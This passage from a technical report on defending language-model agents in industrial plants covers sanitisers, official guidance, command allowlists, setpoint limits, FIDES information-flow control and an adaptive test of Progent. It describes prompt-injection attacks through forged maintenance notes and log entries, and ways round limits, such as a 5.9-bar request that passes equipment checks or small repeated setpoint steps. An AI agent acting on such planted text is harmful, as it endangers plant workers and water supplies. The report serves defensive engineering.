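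The chance that an attack developed on a private copy of the agent will work at the real plant is hard to estimate. The copy would lack the plant's tag names, operator requests and maintenance history, and the plant may have changed the agent's standing instructions. Results from simulated plants differ. No recorded attack session in the nuclear control room defeated all four models, but one text worked on all four open models in the mock SCADA system. An attacker with the same model and sanitiser as the plant should do better than either result suggests, and former employees or contractors could supply many of the missing details.

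A plant can use the same method before an attacker does. Its engineers, or the company that installs the agent, could connect a copy of the agent to a simulated pump and give a few skilled people the sanitiser's code, full feedback and several days to attack it. The attackers should try to change a setpoint using only the records that an outsider or a contractor could write, with disguised advice as well as open instructions. The engineers should then replay the best texts on a second copy with the plant's real tag names and history, to see how well the attacks carry over. They would also need to count the legitimate steps that the sanitiser deleted and the attempts that an operator would have noticed. After changing the model or retraining the sanitiser, they would need new attacks, because replaying the old ones would be another fixed test.

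## Official guidance and checks on the agent's commands

Besides sanitising the text an agent reads, a plant can check the commands the agent requests, regardless of how an attacker worded the text that prompted them. Government agencies have written a good deal about access, limits and human oversight for AI in plants, but very little about the text an agent reads.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

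The main official document is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA wrote with ASD's ACSC and seven other agencies and published on 3 December 2025. Its four voluntary principles are to understand AI, consider whether and how to use it in OT, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and fail-safes.

Prompt injection appears once in the 25-page guidance, as an example in a table of risks. The table refers readers to later passages on secure development, integration and testing, but none explains how to deal with planted text. The agencies do not recommend sanitising or validating an agent's input. They come closest when they advise operators to log and monitor the AI's inputs and outputs, and to add AI-specific attacks to their threat models. They also suggest data loss prevention for prompts, but that is meant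 to keep the plant's information from leaking out.

This omission is weak evidence against sanitisation, because the guidance covers all kinds of machine learning, and most of the AI it describes near the machinery is predictive models that take no text as input.

The agencies advise operators to limit how far AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop. They warn that when an AI system directly influences control, a problem can grow before operators notice it. Where AI updates the control logic, they recommend using safety thresholds, alternative sensors or changes of state as points at which a person steps in.

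Their advice against letting language models make safety decisions is stricter, and is based on the models' unreliability. A model can produce a plausible but false answer without any attacker, so even a perfect sanitiser would not solve this problem.

CISA and its partners want every AI-enabled process to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should decide in advance how poor the AI's results must be before this happens, and their incident plans should include ways to bypass or replace the AI. If the pumping station's agent has already written a six-metre setpoint, switching the agent off leaves that value in the PLC, so the fallback must also restore an approved setpoint.

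The agencies also prefer designs in which the plant pushes selected data out to the AI, and the AI has no standing connection into the control network. This one-way link prevents a deceived agent from sending a command back, but text that an attacker plants in the alarm log still reaches the agent with the rest of the log.

### Guidance since then

In May 2026, six agencies from five countries published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The guidance is about IT environments, although its intended readers include critical infrastructure operators. It recommends never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, and using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. On a cautious reading, changing a setpoint in a water supply does not qualify. Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, a legal summary, counts more than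 100 recommendations and reports that the agencies call human oversight one of several "essential prerequisites".

Two of the risks that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe apply to command checks. An incomplete or outdated list of permitted actions can let an agent do more than anyone intended. If a system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an approval that should have lapsed. For example, a plant could easily give an agent write access for a week of commissioning and forget to remove it.

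Other recent guidance applies "zero trust" to OT, which means continually verifying users, devices and connections because an intruder may already be inside the network. *CISA, Federal Partners Release Zero Trust Guide for Operational Technology* (Jamison, 2026) describes an April 2026 guide that covers network zones and access control. The US National Security Agency published its own guide in October. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* (2026), the agency notes that AI in OT brings new attack surfaces. Verifying identity helps against a stolen password, but not against a deceived agent, which uses its own valid credentials. No agency appears to have published guidance specifically on language-model agents in OT.

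### Read-only access and lists of allowed commands

The most thorough check is to remove the agent's write access. Deleting the write tool from the agent's list may not be enough, because the agent may have another tool, such as one that runs code, that could reach the SCADA server. The agent's account on the server should therefore have no write permission. An instruction not to write is much weaker, as Llama's results in *LogJack* showed.

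If the agent has to act, the plant can restrict it to a short list of commands. Koutidis and colleagues built such a list for IT security, alongside their injection filter. Their model picks one of six actions, such as blocking a network address or disabling a user, and supplies the address or name, but it cannot write the command itself. Ordinary software checks that the action is on the list and the argument has the right form, then builds the command from a template and scans the result. The system also limits how many actions it takes in each cycle and how soon it can repeat an action against the same target.

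They cite NIST's OT guide and IEC 62443 as already prescribing restricted actions for automated responses, so the idea fits existing industrial practice, although they have not measured their system in a plant. An attacker can still influence which allowed action the model picks and which valid argument it supplies. For the pumping station, the list might allow the agent to read tags, request an inspection and propose a reservoir level, but not to start the pump. The attacker could no longer start the pump directly, but could still try to make the agent propose a bad level.

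### A setpoint that passes every limit

The SANS report has the most concrete recommendations for an agent that can write setpoints. As Help Net Security reports them, the plant should compare each AI-generated setpoint with the equipment's specifications, as control systems already do with values operators enter. Further checks between the AI and the controller should reject values outside the equipment's limits, cap how fast a value can change, and flag anything outside the normal operating range. A person should approve safety-related changes.

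Suppose an agent can change the pressure setpoint of a water line. The equipment allows 2 to 6 bar, the setpoint is now 4.0 bar, and the cap is 0.2 bar a minute. If a planted text persuades the agent to request 9 bar, the check refuses. If the agent requests 5.9 bar, the check accepts, and the setpoint reaches that value after

(5.9 − 4.0) / 0.2 = 9.5 minutes

Tonight, however, a crew is cleaning the line and has connected a temporary hose rated for 5 bar. The setpoint exceeds the hose's limit after five minutes. The equipment's specifications don't show this danger, because the permanent equipment can withstand 6 bar.

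The table adds one check that flags values outside the normal range of 3.5 to 4.5 bar and another that sets a temporary limit of 5 bar during cleaning.

| Requested setpoint | Equipment limits | Time to reach it | Normal range | Cleaning limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 bar | Refused | – | – | – |
| 5.9 bar | Accepted | 9.5 minutes | Flagged | Refused |
| 4.8 bar | Accepted | 4 minutes | Flagged | Accepted |
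| 4.4 bar | Accepted | 2 minutes | Not flagged | Accepted |

The cleaning limit catches the harmful request only if the checking software has the information that cleaning is under way. Somebody has to supply that information through a channel the agent cannot write to. Engineers would have to repeat this work for every phase with a different safe range, and they may overlook some. A real limit would also leave a margin below the hose's rating.

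A cap on the rate of change gives people time to react. It also prevents sudden jumps, which could cause an emergency shutdown if the process cannot absorb them. The software has to measure the change over time. If it only checks that each command differs from the last by no more than 0.2 bar, the agent can raise the setpoint from 4.0 to 6.0 bar by sending ten commands in a few seconds. Even a correct cap permits endless small changes up and down, which could wear out a valve, so the plant would also need to limit how often the setpoint changes.

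The last check is an independent safety system, such as the pumping station's float switch. It protects the plant only if the agent cannot bypass it or change its settings. Its protection is also narrow, since the float switch prevents an overflow but not a water shortage if the agent lowers the setpoint. And a safety shutdown may be enough for an attacker who only wants to stop production.

### The cost of asking a person

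An operator who has to approve the agent's commands could catch the request for 5.9 bar, since they may know about the hose. How well this works depends largely on how often the agent asks for approval.

Suppose the agent proposes 40 changes a day and an operator needs two minutes to check each one properly. The checks take 80 minutes a day, which may be more time than the agent saves. If one proposal a year results from an attack, the operator will also see 14,599 that do not, and will probably stop checking carefully. The engineer in the simulated pump attack did so by choosing to accept every tag request. CISA and its partners recognise that false alarms tire operators but do not discuss fatigue from approvals.

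The plant can reduce approval requests by limiting them to flagged or safety-related changes. If that leaves two a day, the operator has time to compare each with the work under way. The approval screen should take the old value, new value and limits directly from the control system. Agents in the AIOpsShield study added true details to false diagnoses, so a persuasive explanation from the agent is poor evidence that the change is safe.

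### FIDES: tracking what untrusted text may influence

Limits on a setpoint apply regardless of where the request came from. Information-flow control takes the source into account by labelling each piece of data and restricting what it may influence. Costa, Köpf and colleagues describe FIDES, a Microsoft agent program that works this way, in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

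In its simplest form, data is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). When the agent combines several pieces of data, the result takes the less trusted label:

T ⊔ T = T, and T ⊔ U = U

The symbol ⊔ means that the two labels are combined. If the model has read *n* pieces of data with labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, its context has the label

ℓ = ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ

Whatever the model produces from that context inherits ℓ. Before a consequential tool call, such as writing a setpoint, ordinary code combines the labels of the call and its arguments, and allows the call only if the result is T. The check doesn't depend on the wording of the text, so the forged maintenance note would fail however plausible it sounded.

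Applied strictly, the rule would make the agent almost useless, because reading one untrusted note would bar it from writing for the rest of the task. FIDES therefore stores untrusted tool results in variables and shows the model only their names. The model can pass a variable to another tool without seeing its contents. At the pumping station, the agent could forward a maintenance note to the operator without reading it, so its context would remain trusted. AIOpsShield's numbered labels similarly hide text, but FIDES can still use the hidden text later.

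When the agent needs information from a note, FIDES can pass the note to a separate language model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer remains untrusted, but its label records that it can carry only one bit of information, and a policy may accept it on that basis.

A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, which is seldom much use to someone trying to steal an email but can start a pump in a plant. A plant should therefore accept such an answer only if the agent would respond safely to either a yes or a no. For example, if the question is whether a note reports bearing noise, "yes" could lead the agent to request an inspection, and "no" could leave its plans unchanged. The operator should still receive the note in case the answer is wrong.

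With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in AgentDojo. With policies enforced, it completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent program with GPT-4o as the model, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With policy checks switched off, the extra machinery reduced utility by 6.3%. AgentDojo's tasks are office work, so these figures are weak evidence of how many maintenance jobs the agent could still do.

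FIDES can also label data with the set of people who might have written it. When data is combined, the result is labelled with everyone in the original sets. This would suit a plant better than labelling data only as trusted or untrusted. A policy could allow a setpoint change only if no one but the control engineers could have written any of the data that influenced it, while still letting a contractor's note lead to an inspection request.

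The guarantee depends on correct labels. If the plant labels the historian as trusted and an attacker can write to it, FIDES will let a false level reading influence the setpoint. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes assigning these labels as the point where real deployments will fail. It also reports that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. A plant should reverse that default, because engineers will eventually connect a new data source and forget to label it.

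FIDES's policies also treat the agent's reply to the user as harmless. A forged note could therefore still corrupt the morning report.

### An adaptive test outside the model

Narisetty and colleagues use "out-of-band" for defences, such as FIDES, that control an agent's actions from outside the model. In June 2026 they reported an adaptive test of one such defence, Progent, which checks every tool call against a set of rules. The check is ordinary code, but a language model writes the rules and can widen them after seeing tool results. The adaptive attack targeted this weakness by presenting the malicious action as a necessary, already authorised step.

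The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo applications. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Application | Attack success, no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks solved under standard attack, without and with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9%, 31.9% |
| Team chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5%, 20.8% |
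| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3%, 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2%, 27.1% |

Progent withstood the attack, but the attack was weak. It did worse than the standard attack, probably because disguising the order also made the agent less likely to follow it. Narisetty and colleagues used one handwritten attack template, whereas Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 attempts per scenario. Narisetty and colleagues' paper has not been peer reviewed, and they work for LaunchSafe, which builds agent-security tools on the same approach. They acknowledge most of these limits and call the result one small data point.

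With Progent, the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task and solved far fewer tasks in two of the three applications. In office work, Progent halved the number of solved tasks without measurably improving security, because the attacks never succeeded even without a defence.

These results don't transfer directly to a limit on a pressure setpoint. A fixed limit needs no extra model calls, and no language model writes it, so planted text cannot make it allow 9 bar. The researchers did not test attacks that use only permitted actions. The request for 5.9 bar is such an attack, and a fixed limit does not stop it.

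### Can a plant rely on a sanitiser and keep write access?

Some security researchers would rely only on removing write access or enforcing limits outside the model. Their best argument is that an attacker can keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in programming tasks, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Newer models may resist better, but none is guaranteed to resist every attack, and no published test shows that a sanitiser would stop the remaining attacks. SQL injection is a useful precedent because it was stopped by means other than better detection.

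A plant may also lose very little by denying the agent write access, since an operator can type in a new setpoint in seconds. Most of the agent's value probably comes from reading the night's alarms and finding the right page of the manual, which need only a read-only account.

Sanitisation is still useful when an agent has lost its write access. If a forged note leads the agent to recommend a higher setpoint and the operator enters it, the attacker has succeeded without the agent issuing a command. A check on the agent's commands does not cover the recommendation. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that defences outside the model do nothing about misleading text, and that filtering the input has value as one layer of defence.

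A sanitiser can also let the agent finish its task by removing planted text before the agent reads it. A command check that refuses a request for 9 bar prevents the harm, but the planted text still misleads the agent, and the operator's original task may remain undone. GPT-4o solved as many AgentDojo tasks with CommandSans as without it, whereas the smaller Qwen model solved many fewer with Progent than without it. The models and conditions differed, so the comparison is loose, and neither test included a maintenance procedure.

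Both arguments are sound, and they conflict only where a plant would let an agent write because a sanitiser protects it. The evidence does not support granting write access on that basis. The engineers should first ask whether they could tolerate an attacker choosing any permitted value at any time. With a range of 2 to 6 bar, they could not, because of the temporary hose. With a range of 3.8 to 4.2 bar and a limit on how often the setpoint changes, they might, and the agent could then keep its write access even if the sanitiser failed. If the engineers can't find a range that is safe in every phase and wide enough to be useful, the agent should only advise. The sanitiser would still help keep that advice reliable, but the operator should check the gauge before acting on a recommendation to change the setpoint.
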